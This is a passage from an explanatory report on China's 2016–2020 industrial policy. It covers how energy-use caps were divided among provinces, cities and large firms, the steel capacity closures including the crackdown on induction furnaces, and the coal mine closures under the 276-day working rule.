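| Shaanxi | 15% | 117 | 21.7 | 6.9% |
| Inner Mongolia | 14% | 189 | 35.7 | 6.7% |
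| Guangxi | 14% | 98 | 18.4 | 6.7% |
| Guizhou | 14% | 99 | 18.5 | 6.6% |
| Yunnan | 14% | 104 | 19.4 | 6.7% |
| Gansu | 14% | 75 | 14.3 | 6.7% |
| Ningxia | 14% | 54 | 15.0 | 8.2% |
| Hainan | 10% | 19 | 6.6 | 8.3% |
| Qinghai | 10% | 41 | 11.2 | 7.1% |
| Xinjiang | 10% | 157 | 35.4 | 6.4% |

The break-even rate is between 5.9 and 6.9 percent for 23 of the 30 provinces. For the country as a whole it is about 6.5 percent, the same as the national growth target for 2016–2020. This suggests that the planners calculated the increments from a growth forecast and the intensity targets.

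The provinces had their own growth targets, and Hunan's was 8.5 percent a year. At that rate, a 16 percent cut in intensity would still have let its energy use rise by 26 percent, but its increment allowed only 15 percent. To meet both its growth target and its energy cap, Hunan would have needed to cut intensity by 23 percent. Because the penalties for exceeding the cap were mild, Hunan's officials probably treated the cap as the least urgent of the three targets.

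### Jiangsu divides its share

Jiangsu passed its targets on to its 13 cities in June 2017, a year and a half into the plan period. It kept the province-wide ceiling of 337.15 Mtce but gave the cities only 30.00 Mtce of the 34.80 Mtce increment. (The printed city figures add up to 29.98.) Suzhou, a manufacturing centre near Shanghai, received 6.26 Mtce, more than a fifth of the cities' total. Nanjing, the provincial capital, received 4.42 Mtce, and Suqian, in the poorer north, received 0.47 Mtce.

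The province did not say why it kept back 4.80 Mtce, or 14 percent of its increment. It may have wanted a reserve for large projects whose location it had not yet decided, a safety margin like the one Chenzhou built into its pollution targets, or both.

The cities' shares were also provisional, because Jiangsu did not have verified figures for each city's total energy use. National statisticians checked the provincial total, but the province checked only the energy use of its cities' larger industrial firms. It therefore started from those firms' consumption and adjusted for each city's stage of development, changes in its economy and the province's regional plans, without giving weights for these adjustments. It promised to revise the shares once it had verified city totals for 2015.

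Using industrial consumption as the base left out energy used by homes, offices, shops, small workshops and vehicles, even though that energy counted towards a city's total. A city with a few large chemical plants would have a larger base than a city with the same total consumption spread over many small users. Unless the later adjustments corrected for this, the method favoured cities that already had heavy industry.

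At city level, the target for energy intensity and the limit on growth in total energy use were only weakly related, as Lianyungang and Suqian show. Both cities had to cut intensity by 10 percent, but Lianyungang was allowed to increase its energy use by 1.54 Mtce, more than three times Suqian's allowed increase. Lianyungang is a port, and the province may have expected industry to move there.

### Sectors and firms

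Document 74 also set indicators for industries, buildings, transport and public institutions. Nearly all of these were ratios, and no industry received a fixed amount of energy. Power stations had to burn 306 grams of coal equivalent per kilowatt-hour in 2020, down from 315, and steelmakers had to use 560 kilograms per tonne of steel, down from 572. New large cloud data centres had to achieve a power usage effectiveness (total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches the computers) below 1.5.

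The physical indicators were also modest. Steel had to improve by 2 percent, aluminium by 1 percent, cement clinker by 6 percent and paper by 9 percent. Yet energy use per yuan of industrial value added had to fall by 18 percent. Better furnaces and kilns could supply only a small part of that cut. Most of it had to come from making more valuable products, or from other industries growing faster than steel and cement.

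Large users received fixed amounts of energy under a programme called "hundred, thousand, ten thousand", named after its three size classes of energy user. The central government assessed the largest users, provinces assessed the middle group, and cities assessed the rest. Each user had to manage its energy through a yearly budget.

The Guizhou Development and Reform Commission's *省发展改革委等8单位关于印发贵州省重点用能单位“百千万”行动实施方案的通知* (2018) shows how this worked in a poor, coal-rich south-western province. The top class was for users of more than 3 Mtce in 2015, and the middle class was for users of 0.5 to 3 Mtce. The bottom class covered smaller users, down to 10,000 tce for industrial firms and 5,000 tce for transport companies, public institutions and similar users. Guizhou had no users in the top class, 23 in the middle and 227 in the bottom.

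All 250 are listed by name, each with a cap in tonnes of coal equivalent (tce). The 2020 caps were 2,145,100 tce for the Shuicheng steelworks, 118,800 for the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai and 12,080 for the chilli-sauce maker Lao Gan Ma. The only university on the list, Guizhou University, has a cap of 7,160 tce in one line of the table and 7,240 in the subtotal below it, which suggests that the figures were not checked carefully.

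For almost every user, the cap fell by the same number of tonnes each year. The Shuicheng steelworks, for example, had to save 42,500 tce over five years, so its cap fell by 8,500 tce a year. Together, the 250 users had to save 1.54 Mtce, or 2.4 percent of a starting level of about 63.9 Mtce (the caps plus the required savings). Among the 23 users in the middle class, the required savings ranged from about half a percent at one power station to 5 percent at another. Some smaller users had to save a much larger share, including a coking firm with a target of about 9 percent.

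Guizhou as a whole could meanwhile use 18.5 Mtce more in 2020 than in 2015. Since the established large users had to use slightly less, the whole increase was available for new projects, smaller firms and households. This choice about who should have the growth was rather severe for a successful firm on the list. But the rules let the province and its cities adjust the list when a firm merged, closed or changed greatly in size, so an expanding firm had a way to ask for more.

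The caps for 2018 came with a notice dated 18 December 2018, less than two weeks before the year ended. Officials may have told firms their figures earlier, but a firm that learned its cap from the notice could have met it only if its energy use was already low enough or if it shut down. The division took two years to get from the State Council to Guizhou's factories.

Firms that missed their caps faced an energy audit, naming in the press, restricted bank lending and a freeze on approvals for new energy-intensive projects. Whether a state-owned firm met its cap also affected its managers' pay. The programme required energy users to connect their meters to a provincial monitoring platform, which sent the data to a national one. This was a clear improvement on the system Kostka and Goron had seen in Chenzhou, where officials had nothing to check firms' own reports against.

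In document 74, the State Council also called for pilot markets in several regions where firms could trade energy quotas (*yongneng quan*, literally "rights to use energy"). A firm that used less than its quota could sell the difference to one that needed more. Trading would let energy move to the firms that valued it most without a planner having to identify them, but it works only if quotas are strict enough to make firms want to buy.

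Jiangsu set out its own version in its energy-saving plan of June 2017. In nine cities, a firm that added capacity in steel, chemicals, building materials or another energy-intensive industry had to offset the energy the new plant would use by buying at least as much in savings from other firms' projects. This resembles the capacity swap in steel. Savings are harder to check than quotas, which require measuring only the energy a firm used. A saving also depends on how much a plant would have used without the project, which can't be metered. Neither plan set a volume or a price for the trades, and there is little sign that trading changed how much energy any province used.

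### What happened by 2020

According to Dialogue Earth's *Without a carbon cap, you can’t provide strong support*, China stayed below its ceiling of 5 billion tce. But it missed its target of cutting energy intensity by 15 percent. *China’s Policy Transition from Energy to Emissions Control* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2026) puts the national cut at 13.2 percent.

The formula shows how a country can meet its cap on total energy use but miss its intensity target. With a 13.2 percent cut in intensity, energy use stays below 5 billion tce as long as GDP grows by less than about 6 percent a year. The planners had expected 6.5 percent, but then the pandemic hit in the last year of the plan. Slow growth therefore helped keep the country below the cap, so the result is little evidence of whether the cap would have held in a boom.

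Li and colleagues found that 22 of the 30 provinces they studied met their intensity targets. Shanghai, Guizhou and Sichuan did best, with cuts of about 33 percent. Intensity rose in Shanxi and Inner Mongolia, both major coal producers. Most of the provinces that missed their targets were in the north, where coal mining, heavy industry and winter heating pushed up energy use. More than half of the provinces that missed also had slow GDP growth.

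The researchers calculated these figures themselves and warn that official assessments may differ. The differences could be large. Dialogue Earth reported that checks in 2017 found Ningxia, Xinjiang and Liaoning off track for both targets, but Li and colleagues count all three as having met their intensity targets by 2020. The provinces may have caught up, or the two sets of data may disagree. It is also odd that so many provinces did well while the country as a whole fell short, even allowing for the weight of a few large provinces that missed their targets. The figure of 22 is therefore best treated as a rough estimate.

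More provinces fell behind towards the end. Inner Mongolia was lagging in 2019, and over a third of all provinces were off target in the first three quarters of 2020. People close to the planning commissions in Inner Mongolia and Shaanxi told a Chinese energy newspaper that their provinces had approved too many energy-intensive projects too quickly. Some provinces asked the central government not to count projects it had placed there to serve the whole country, and it partly agreed in the next plan.

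Dialogue Earth discusses Zhejiang as an example of a fast-growing economy that can meet its energy intensity target and still exceed its cap. Late in 2020 the province restricted electricity use to get back under its cap, which considerably inconvenienced residents. When provinces cut power in 2010, they were trying to reduce energy use per unit of GDP, so it helped to cut off users who produced little GDP. Under a cap every tonne counts the same, so an official who is short of time can cut power to any user.

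Zhang Shuwei, who directs the Draworld Environmental Research Centre, argued more broadly from the episode that provinces differ greatly in how far they can adjust their energy use, and that officials cannot realistically be expected to have the information they would need to divide energy use among them well. The energy data had improved, however. Song Ranping of the World Resources Institute noted that provinces now had offices to audit the figures firms submitted, and that the system for checking energy use was far ahead of the one for carbon emissions. These audits do not resolve Zhang's objection, because they establish how much energy a factory has used, while officials must decide how much it should have next year.

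A cap on total energy use also counts wind energy the same as coal energy. The State Council partly anticipated this and did not count renewable energy beyond the planned amount. But in Li and colleagues' data, Guangxi still missed its intensity target while its carbon emissions from energy fell by 2 percent. By 2020 it got 26 percent of its energy from non-fossil sources, compared with 15.9 percent for the country as a whole.

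### Inspectors from Beijing

The NDRC's yearly grading relied heavily on reports that provincial governments wrote about their own performance, and the teams sent to check usually announced their visits months ahead. Central environmental inspectors, who are based in the Ministry of Ecology and Environment, report on a province without going through its governor. In the second half of 2021, for example, their teams spent a month in each of five provinces, as Hou (2021) reported in *Five provinces criticized for high emissions*.

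In 2021 reports on the 13th plan period, inspectors criticized eight provinces over energy-intensive projects, according to Dialogue Earth's *Provinces criticised for missing energy intensity targets*. Shanxi had 101 such projects under construction, 71 of them without approval. Hou (2021) reported in *Shanxi inspection shows country's commitment to green development* that five coking plants in the Shanxi city of Jinzhong had built or upgraded facilities after 2019 without the required procedures, including environmental impact assessments. Shanxi had also relaxed its target for coal's share of its energy use from 73 to 80 percent, then missed the relaxed target.

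Other findings showed that officials had failed to enforce the rules. Liaoning's authorities had waived penalties for unapproved projects. Guangxi's provincial government gave cities that missed their energy targets only a verbal reprimand. Some local governments charged heavily polluting industries less for electricity when they were supposed to charge them more, arguing that this used up surplus power. No province would have reported these failures itself, and a grading system based only on energy totals would not have revealed them.

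The inspections spread to more regions during the year. In July, reports on five of these regions all criticized projects with high energy use and emissions, according to *High-carbon projects in inspectors' sights* (Hou, 2021).

Unlike the NDRC, the inspectors could establish a violation without knowing the province's GDP or trusting its energy accounts, because a half-built coking plant is visible and either has a permit or doesn't. The count of 71 is limited evidence, since it measures projects rather than tonnes and a missing permit does not prove that a plant would have taken Shanxi over its cap. But it does show that the approval system, which was meant to stop new plants before they used any energy, had failed for most of the projects it covered. The 13th plan was over by the time the inspectors published their findings, and any of those plants that began operating would add to Shanxi's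 energy use under the next plan.

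## 2016–2018: steel closures shared out among provinces

In 2016 the central government also began to divide cuts in steel capacity among the provinces. By then firms could make far more steel than they could sell. In *中国鉄鋼業における過剰能力削減政策*, a study of the closures, Kawabata and Yin (2020), two economists at Tohoku University in Japan, put China's nominal capacity in 2015 at 1,127 million tonnes and its output at 804 million, so more than 320 million tonnes of capacity was idle. Exports reached 112 million tonnes and led to trade disputes. State-owned steelmakers as a group had made losses in three of the previous four years.

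### The decision of February 2016

The State Council adopted its steel decision, document 6 of 2016, on 1 February and published it three days later. The industry had to close 100–150 million tonnes of crude steel capacity in five years, according to an outline by Liu (2016) of the Mizuho Research Institute. The decision banned projects that added capacity. It told officials to enforce existing rules on pollution, energy use, quality and safety, and to push out plants that broke them. It also extended the target responsibility system to the closures. (Coal had its own decision.)

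Steelmakers had to shut down blast furnaces (which make iron from ore) of 400 cubic metres or less, whatever their condition. The same applied to converters (which turn that iron into steel) and electric furnaces with a capacity of 30 tonnes or less. Sound firms were to get more credit, and bankrupt mills could convert their land to new uses such as services.

MIIT's November 2016 plan added a goal of using 80 percent of steel capacity, up from 71 percent. China could have met this goal without changing output by demolishing 122 million tonnes of idle furnace capacity, since output of 804 million tonnes is 80 percent of the remaining 1,005 million.

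Officials did not agree on the starting capacity. Luo Tiejun of MIIT told a conference that the closures would leave about 1.13 billion tonnes in 2020 (Business Recorder, *China to cut steel capacity to 1.13 billion tonnes by 2020*, 2016). That implies a starting point of 1.23 to 1.28 billion, at least 100 million tonnes above the figure Kawabata and Yin use. Premier Li Keqiang later described a cut of 140 million tonnes as 12 percent of 2015 capacity, which implies about 1.17 billion. These baselines differ by nearly as much as the cut.

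### Dividing the closures

The NDRC gave closure tasks to 30 provinces and all the large state-owned steel companies, according to Kallanish's *China NDRC confirms capacity reduction target* (2016). Firms owned by the central government had to cut their steel capacity by 10 percent over 2016–2017, as Steel Technology's *China's Government-Controlled Firms To Cut Steel And Coal Capacity Cabinet* (2016) reported. One of them, Baosteel, agreed to close 9.2 million tonnes of capacity by 2018.

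At a State Council briefing on 19 August 2016, Zhou Changyi of MIIT said that his ministry and the provinces had spent most of the first half of the year turning the national goal into a list of named firms and furnaces (transcript on the government's website, gov.cn, 2016). Drafts passed between levels of government several times, and provinces signed their pledges only in June. Unlike an energy target, a steel pledge identified the equipment to be shut down, so an inspector could later visit the site and check.

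Lian Weiliang, a deputy head of the NDRC, said that outdated plants had to close, advanced plants were exempt, and plants in between would give up a certain proportion of their capacity. He did not explain how to tell an advanced plant from an ordinary one. Kawabata and Yin found that most of the furnaces provinces closed were above the legal minimum size. Provinces picked them out one by one as relatively small, old or dirty, and officials settled many of these cases through discretion and bargaining. A clear size limit would have left less room for argument, but too few furnaces would have closed.

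Hebei, Shandong and Jiangsu had targets totalling 81.6 million tonnes, more than half the national total. Hebei, the largest steelmaking province, closed 39.2 million tonnes of steelmaking capacity and 35.7 million tonnes of ironmaking capacity in 2016–2018. Liaoning, in the north-east, planned to close 6.0 million tonnes in 2016. Zhejiang's target for the whole period to 2020 was only 2 million tonnes.

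Guangdong met its 2016 closure goal by closing 3.07 million tonnes of steel capacity. Kallanish's *Guangdong completes 2016 capacity elimination goal* reproduces the province's list of 14 plants, 12 of which had only induction furnaces (small, mostly illegal furnaces that melt scrap). Guangdong's steel output still rose by 35 percent in the first ten months of the year, almost entirely because Baosteel had opened a large new works at Zhanjiang.

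Liaoning had also listed induction furnaces at 16 firms among its closures. At the end of 2016 the central government ruled that such furnaces could not count towards the target, because they had never been part of official capacity. Kawabata and Yin report that the government rejected figures from several provinces for this reason. Yet in May 2017 Guangdong was among the provinces due a reward for exceeding their steel targets. Guangdong may have closed other plants as well, or the government may not have applied the ruling strictly.

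### Aid for workers

The government expected the closures to affect 500,000 steelworkers. It set aside 100 billion yuan for steel and coal together, mainly to find workers new jobs or pay them to leave. The finance ministry divided 80 percent of the money among local governments and central state-owned firms based on how much capacity they had to close, how many workers they had to resettle and how difficult that would be, according to a statement reproduced by Tingroom. The other 20 percent depended on results. Lian said that those who closed more, and closed earlier, would receive more. Those who fell behind would lose some of their money and be held accountable under their pledges.

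By August 2016 the central government had handed out 30.7 billion yuan. SteelOrbis' *State Council* (2017) reported that the steel and coal industries had relocated 700,000 workers by the end of the year, so the money came to about 44,000 yuan per worker. Hebei spent a similar amount per worker, about 42,000 yuan, or 468 million yuan for 11,061 workers.

Guizhou's detailed rules for the fund allowed firms to spend it on severance pay, unpaid wages, pension and medical contributions for workers who retired early, and living allowances for those who moved to other jobs in the same company. The State Council's decision also barred firms from carrying out a resettlement plan until their workers, or the workers' elected congress, had discussed and approved it. TISCO (2016), a steelmaker in Shanxi, printed this rule in its newspaper.

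The money suited state-owned firms better than private ones. Guizhou's rules reserved it mainly for workers at state-owned firms, though eligible private firms could also receive some. The Development Research Center of the State Council (2016) observed that private steelmakers could shed workers more easily and worried more about their debts and investments. The fund did little to cover these. A private owner who gave up a furnace lost the income that serviced his loans, so he had more reason to resist closure or hide the furnace.

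The bonuses also went to places that needed them less. China Daily's *Nine capacity cut champs to be rewarded* (2017) named Zhejiang, Jiangxi, Guangdong and Fujian as the four provinces due a reward for steel. Zhejiang's economy was growing by 8 percent a year, so its laid-off workers could find other jobs fairly easily. Jilin's was growing by 2.4 percent, and it had to close 800,000 tonnes of steel capacity in 2017 alone. An analyst at the coal industry's association argued that struggling provinces should receive more from Beijing. Beijing did consider difficulty when dividing the larger part of the fund, but the bonus rewarded provinces for doing more than it had asked, which was easiest where the task was small.

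### Closing what was already idle

The goal for 2016 was to close 45 million tonnes of steel capacity. The NDRC announced that the country had met it by the end of October, and the State Council later gave the year's total as 65 million tonnes. Steel output still rose slightly.

Idle capacity was a large part of the explanation. Liu Zhenjiang, party secretary of the China Iron & Steel Association, the main industry body, told a seminar that about 74 percent of the 45 million tonnes had not been producing anything, according to *Why Chinese steel output is up despite capacity cuts* (Tan, 2016). Tan, who covered steel for S&P Global, pointed out that local officials improved their chances of promotion by exceeding their targets, and that closing idle furnaces was the easiest way to do so.

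Feng's *Efforts to cut steel capacity not working* reported that 14 of the 24 provinces and cities with closure tasks had cut only idle capacity. In February 2017 Greenpeace published a report by Custeel, a Chinese steel information firm, which calculated that operating capacity had risen by more than 36 million tonnes over the year. Bai and Butterworth, analysts at the consultancy CRU, replied that China's capacity had fallen by about 60 million tonnes.

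The table shows what each source counted as closed, in millions of tonnes. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Source | Closed in 2016 | Already idle | Working until closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Iron & Steel Association (target only) | 45 | 33 | 12 |
| Custeel, for Greenpeace | 85 | 61 | 24 |
| CRU | 67 | 44 | 23 |

Custeel and CRU therefore agreed almost exactly on how much working capacity had closed, but disagreed about the furnaces that started up. For operating capacity to rise by 36 million tonnes after a loss of 24 million, about 60 million tonnes must have come into use during the year. Custeel counted this as an increase, even though much of it came from restarting old furnaces.

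Bai and Butterworth counted only permanent closures, then subtracted new capacity at Zhanjiang and small improvements at existing plants. They estimated that steelmakers had voluntarily shut down 60 million tonnes of capacity in late 2015, when prices collapsed. They left out restarts of those furnaces, which no one had dismantled and which had therefore remained part of China's capacity.

Suppose the invented steel town demolishes its idle furnace while a neighbouring town restarts one of the same size. Capacity rises by 1 million tonnes under Custeel's method and falls by 1 million under CRU's. Custeel's figure is more useful for explaining that year's output and air pollution, while CRU's is more useful for estimating how much steel the country could make in the next boom.

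Xu Zhaoyuan, of the Development Research Center of the State Council, took a position close to CRU's, arguing that any furnace that could restart should count as effective capacity, so removing it was useful. Custeel's own finding that many idle furnaces restarted in 2016 supports this. But owners chose which idle furnaces to give up, and presumably gave up the ones they least expected to use again. Demolishing 44 or 61 million tonnes of idle capacity therefore probably prevented much less than that amount of future production.

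Steel output did not fall, because the remaining mills had ample spare capacity. Subtracting the official 65 million tonnes of closures from 2015 capacity leaves about 1,060 million tonnes, and mills produced 808 million in 2016. Tan noted that steelmaking had also been profitable since the start of the year, so mills had good reason to run their remaining furnaces.

### The furnaces missing from the statistics

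The next campaign targeted furnaces that did produce steel but did not appear in the official figures. These were induction furnaces, which melt scrap with an electric coil. Most of those on Guangdong's list held between 6 and 20 tonnes. Steel made this way, called *ditiaogang* in Chinese, is dangerous when builders use it as reinforcing bar, because the method gives little control over its composition.

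The central government had been trying to close these furnaces since 2002. Tan (2017) describes how operators stayed out of official statistics and avoided inspectors. They rarely issued invoices, employed few permanent staff, sold locally and allegedly put forged labels from well-known steelmakers on their products. When the government raised the minimum legal size, some installed bigger furnaces or added refining equipment that they never switched on. Others took their furnaces apart before an inspection and reassembled them afterwards. Because the furnaces were unregistered, inspectors often did not know where to look.

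Estimates of these furnaces' capacity before the campaign ranged from 80 to 120 million tonnes a year. Estimates of their output varied even more. Tan gives 30–50 million tonnes for 2016, while Kawabata and Yin cite an estimate of 88 million for 2015. Some of this steel entered the official figures later, when legal mills bought it as unfinished billets and rolled it into bars. The statistics could then include the bars but not the steel they were made from.

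### From Jiangsu to a national ban

The campaign grew out of two cases. In July 2016 the authorities exposed Huada, a small company in Jiangsu that had illegally made up to 175,000 tonnes of low-quality steel and sold 640 million yuan's worth. Local governments demolished its production lines. In Hebei, Anfeng, a larger company, had built ironmaking equipment illegally and made iron and steel without permission.

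According to Tan (2017), in *Timeline*, Jiangsu province sent out its own inspection teams on 1 December, and Shandong and Sichuan soon followed. On 6 December the government of Tangshan, a steelmaking city in Hebei, ordered the immediate demolition of any induction furnace inspectors found.

Beijing made the search national with a notice of 26 December that required provinces to check every steel and coal company (reproduced in China Energy Portal's *Supplementary notice on resolutely restricting illegal new production capacity*, 2016). By 20 January they had to list the firms that had added capacity illegally, made *ditiaogang* or restarted closed plants. Officials who had hidden a case or failed to look for it would be held responsible if a member of the public or a journalist later exposed it.

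Four days later the State Council punished officials over Huada and Anfeng. It held 111 people to account in Jiangsu and 20 in Hebei. A vice-governor of Jiangsu received a demerit on his record, and a vice-governor of Hebei received a formal warning. According to gov.cn's *Two steel producers punished for violating capacity cut rules* (2016), inspections after the Huada case had found 63 more illegal producers in ten of Jiangsu's cities, with a combined capacity of 12.33 million tonnes. That capacity was about 70 times what Huada had produced. Jiangsu already had one of the country's largest closure targets.

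The punishments made it riskier for local leaders to tolerate illegal mills. The mills brought jobs and tax revenue, but allowing them to operate could now damage a vice-governor's career. The penalties for the two vice-governors were still fairly light, as neither lost his post in these decisions.

In January 2017 the chairman of the steel association announced that the central government had set a 30 June deadline for eliminating the furnaces. A few days later MIIT banned scrap dealers from selling to them. On 15 February the NDRC and four other agencies forbade banks to lend to the offending companies. By then Hongtai, a company in Jiangsu, had sealed ten furnaces with a capacity of 2 million tonnes and promised to dismantle them by the end of the month.

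On 23 February the steel association published a short list of exceptions to the ban, including casting and the production of stainless and other special steels. Some producers evidently took advantage of these exceptions. The national work plan in gov.cn's *2020年钢铁化解过剩产能工作要点* (2020) gave provinces until the end of 2020 to stop firms from illegally making stainless and tool steel in induction furnaces.

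MIIT also used its list of approved steelmakers, which it began in 2009. In April 2017 it removed companies from the list for the first time, dropping 29 for breaking environmental rules or being out of production for too long, and warned another 40. Caixin Global's *China Removes Steel Makers From ‘Qualified’ List for First Time* (2017) reported that the 29 did not have to close immediately, and that the punishment for firms that failed to improve was unclear.

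The government announced that it had removed 140 million tonnes of induction-furnace capacity in 2017, more than the highest earlier estimate. Provinces may have found furnaces no one knew about, or they may have overstated the size of those they scrapped, since a higher figure now reflected well on them. There was no independent record of the furnaces to check the figure against.

### Keeping furnaces closed

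The 2018 work plan, published in the Guizhou government's *2018年钢铁化解过剩产能工作要点* (2018), set a smaller goal of about 30 million tonnes. Under the plan, provinces were not to spread the closures evenly among firms or impose indiscriminate cuts. Preventing closed plants from reopening was also a priority. Officials had to monitor the sites by satellite, and the steel association ran a platform where anyone could report an illegal furnace.

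A case in Ningxia shows why tip-offs mattered. In August 2017 a county bureau registered a company's project as a furnace for manganese-rich slag, with equipment to reuse its waste gas. The plan included a converter and a caster that would have made steel billets. The company began building ten days later, without closing any old steel capacity in exchange and without environmental, safety or energy approval. According to a 2018 NDRC circular, the regional government received a tip-off on 12 April 2018 and began checking the next day. The county stopped the work on 19 April, when the company had spent 199 million yuan and nearly finished the building's frame. The county had registered the project itself, so it had the information to object eight months earlier.

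The documented discoveries of induction furnaces in Jiangsu and Ningxia came from site inspections and informants. Electricity records might also reveal these furnaces, which need a large supply of power. Under the 2018 plan, energy-use inspectors and other officials were to devise ways of detecting them.

In the north, the government also limited how much the surviving mills could produce. Under an August 2017 plan covering Beijing, Tianjin and 26 other cities, the most important steelmaking cities had to halve steel production during the winter heating season to reduce smog. Local governments used the winter limits to press the dirtiest mills to close permanently. The restrictions also covered coal boilers, which disrupted heating supplies, and in 2018 the government relied more on stricter emission standards.

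### Do ordered closures work?

Chen Qingtai, a former leader of the Development Research Center of the State Council, argued that government-ordered closures don't work. He counted five attempts to cut steel capacity between 2003 and 2014, when output rose by 2.7 times.

The earlier attempts did not reduce total capacity. Kawabata and Yin report that provinces closed 95 million tonnes of steelmaking capacity in 2011–2015, but the national total kept growing. Officials had concentrated on removing small furnaces and had no effective way to stop firms from building large ones. The National Audit Office found that two large state-owned steelmakers, Baosteel and Angang, had illegally added capacity in those years, according to Kallanish's *China disgraces Baosteel for previous illegal newly-added capacity* (2017).

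The 2016–2018 closures went better than earlier rounds. The government announced that 155 million tonnes of capacity had closed by the end of 2018, two years early. About 90 million tonnes of that closed in 2017 and 2018, when the goals totalled 80 million. Kawabata and Yin accept that capacity fell overall and that the government eliminated most informal production, but they also found that capacity kept growing in places officials weren't monitoring. The main difference from earlier rounds was the capacity swap rule, though it also had loopholes.

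Steel output is a misleading test of the closures after 2016, because builders who had bought uncounted steel from induction furnaces now had to buy from mills in the official statistics. China's share of world steel output rose from 49.3 percent in 2014 to 53.3 percent in 2019, which makes the closures look much less successful if Chen's test is output. But if the higher estimate is right, up to 88 million tonnes could have moved into the official figures without China making any more steel. Chen was right that closures alone had failed, but the evidence from 2016–2018 does not support his broader claim that orders cannot reduce capacity.

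His criticism applies better to the choice of which plants to close. Kawabata and Yin conclude that nothing in the process ensured that the least efficient plants closed. Where the policy had an effect, it tended to remove small private mills and rescue large state-owned ones. One study they cite classed eight of 17 listed steelmakers, all eight of them state-owned, as "zombies", firms that survived only with outside support. The government merged some of these companies with stronger ones and took others through bankruptcy, but most of the failed companies' furnaces kept running. At Bohai Steel in Tianjin, the 2019 restructuring dealt with 165 billion yuan of steel-related debt, mostly by turning it into shares, and a private steelmaker took over the business.

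### Profits and prices

Lian credited the closures with the rise in steel prices in 2016, arguing that demand could not explain it because steel consumption had fallen by 1.9 percent in the first seven months of the year. However, output had fallen by only 0.5 percent, and most of the furnaces on the closure lists had already been idle. The timing doesn't fit either, because steelmaking became profitable early in 2016, when provinces were still negotiating over which furnaces to close. A more likely cause is the 60 million tonnes of capacity that loss-making firms had shut down on their own in late 2015, especially as many of those furnaces started up again once prices recovered.

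The case for the government's influence is stronger in 2017, because induction furnaces had been supplying customers. On the estimates above, they had made the equivalent of 4 to 11 percent of official output. Steel and iron ore futures rose by their daily limits on the day the steel association's chairman announced the June deadline. By late February, the price of reinforcing bar in Beijing had risen 32 percent since the start of the year, while the price of hot-rolled coil, a flat product that induction furnaces did not usually supply, had risen 4 percent. A general rise in demand would not easily explain this gap.

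Some traders thought the increase was mostly speculation, citing modest demand and growing steel stocks. They may have been right about those first two months, when most of the furnaces had yet to close. Over the longer period, legal mills gained customers as the illegal ones closed, and the winter limits restricted supply further. But these gains also depended on steel consumption, which MIIT had expected to fall to 650–700 million tonnes a year by 2020. If it had fallen that far in 2017 and 2018, the surviving mills would have lost much of the benefit.

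## 2016–2020: coal closures and the 276-day rule

Coal miners began 2016 with much the same problems as steelmakers. Coal prices had been falling since May 2013. In *Unintended consequences of China's coal capacity cut policy* (2018), Shi, Rioux and Galkin note that only 10 of 265 mines surveyed in Shanxi, Shaanxi and Inner Mongolia could make a profit on coal for the northern ports in January 2016. *De-Capacity Policy Effect on China's Coal Industry* (Hao, Song and colleagues, 2019) reports that the share of coal companies losing money rose from 11 percent in 2011 to 32 percent in 2015, and that the industry's total profit fell by 90 percent.

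The government closed coal mines as well as steel furnaces. It also limited every mine to 276 working days a year, down from a higher number, and by the autumn officials were worried about a coal shortage.

### Two cuts at once

The State Council (2016) issued its coal decision on 1 February, the same day it adopted its steel decision. Mines with a combined annual capacity of about 500 million tonnes were to close within three to five years, and companies were to shrink and restructure another 500 million tonnes. The government also stopped approving new mines for three years, with some exceptions. Small mines with bad safety records had to close first, according to the summary in the IEA's *Opinions of the State Council on Resolving Overcapacity in the Coal Industry*.

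The government aimed to close 250 million tonnes of coal capacity in 2016 and reported closing 290 million. As in steel, much of this capacity was already idle. Shi and colleagues cite a survey of coal companies which suggests that only 43 percent of the closed capacity, or about 125 million tonnes, had been in use.

The second cut was a single clause in the same decision. Officials had to recalculate each mine's permitted output on the basis of 276 working days a year instead of 330. CRU dates the start of this rule to 1 April 2016. The arithmetic is the same for every mine:

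276 ÷ 330 = 0.836, a cut of about 16 percent

Shi and colleagues put China's coal capacity in 2015 at 4.29 billion tonnes, so the 276-day rule removed roughly 690 million tonnes, more than five times the working capacity that closed in 2016.

The 16 percent cut was also larger than the surplus, even without any mine closures. Mines produced 3.41 billion tonnes in 2016, 9 percent less than the year before, so 2015 output was about 3.75 billion. On these figures, about 13 percent of capacity was spare in 2015.

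The rule treated low-cost and high-cost mines alike. Suppose two mines are each permitted to dig 10 million tonnes a year, one at a cost of 150 yuan a tonne and the other at 350. The rule cuts 1.64 million tonnes from each. If the high-cost mine made the whole cut instead, the two would produce the same amount of coal for about 330 million yuan less.

Tashan, in Shanxi, was one mine that lost output this way. *Tashan Coal Mine adopts leaner approach* (Zhao and Sun, 2016) describes it as the world's largest single-entry underground mine. It had cut its capacity by 15 percent in four months, and its director said it was following the 276-day limit strictly.

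A uniform cut did have advantages for the planners. It was easy to defend, like the near-uniform energy targets, and they could announce it without the months of negotiation that the steel lists required. It also applied to working mines, so owners could not comply by giving up a disused shaft.

### From surplus to shortage

The closures started slowly, and for months the NDRC warned about the pace. Lelyveld (2016), in *China Missteps Disrupt Coal Supplies*, reports that the industry had met only 29 percent of its annual goal by the middle of the year and 60 percent by the end of August.

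Output in June was already 16.6 percent lower than a year earlier, almost exactly the cut the 276-day rule implied. Prices climbed steeply in July. Stocks at coal-fired power stations fell to less than 20 days' supply before the winter heating season began.

The NDRC responded with a three-step plan tied to the price of coal at ports on the Bohai Sea, in northern China. Above 460 yuan a tonne, 53 mines in the main coal provinces could together produce an extra 0.2 million tonnes a day. Above 480 yuan, 66 mines could produce an extra 0.3 million, and above 500 yuan, 74 of the most advanced mines could produce an extra 0.5 million. But the 276-day rule had removed about 1.9 million tonnes a day, so even the last step restored only about a quarter of that. The price passed all three thresholds too quickly for the government to respond.

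The NDRC then let about 900 mines raise output by a combined million tonnes a day. On 31 October, coal at the main port reached 672 yuan a tonne, its highest price since 2012 and over 50 percent more than in June. Production over the first ten months was 10.7 percent lower than a year earlier, and October's imports were 55 percent higher.

Officials also called coal companies to a series of emergency meetings and asked them to set lower prices in their 2017 contracts. By 8 November the two largest producers, Shenhua and ChinaCoal, had signed contracts with power companies at a base price of 535 yuan, 24 percent below the market price.

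In mid-November the NDRC let all mines return to 330 days. Shi and colleagues date the end of the rule to late October, perhaps because the NDRC relaxed it in stages. The rule had been in force for about seven months. In January 2017 the NDRC still listed flexible working days among five measures for keeping the market stable, according to *Black gold capacity cuts will not destabilize market* (Yang, 2017).

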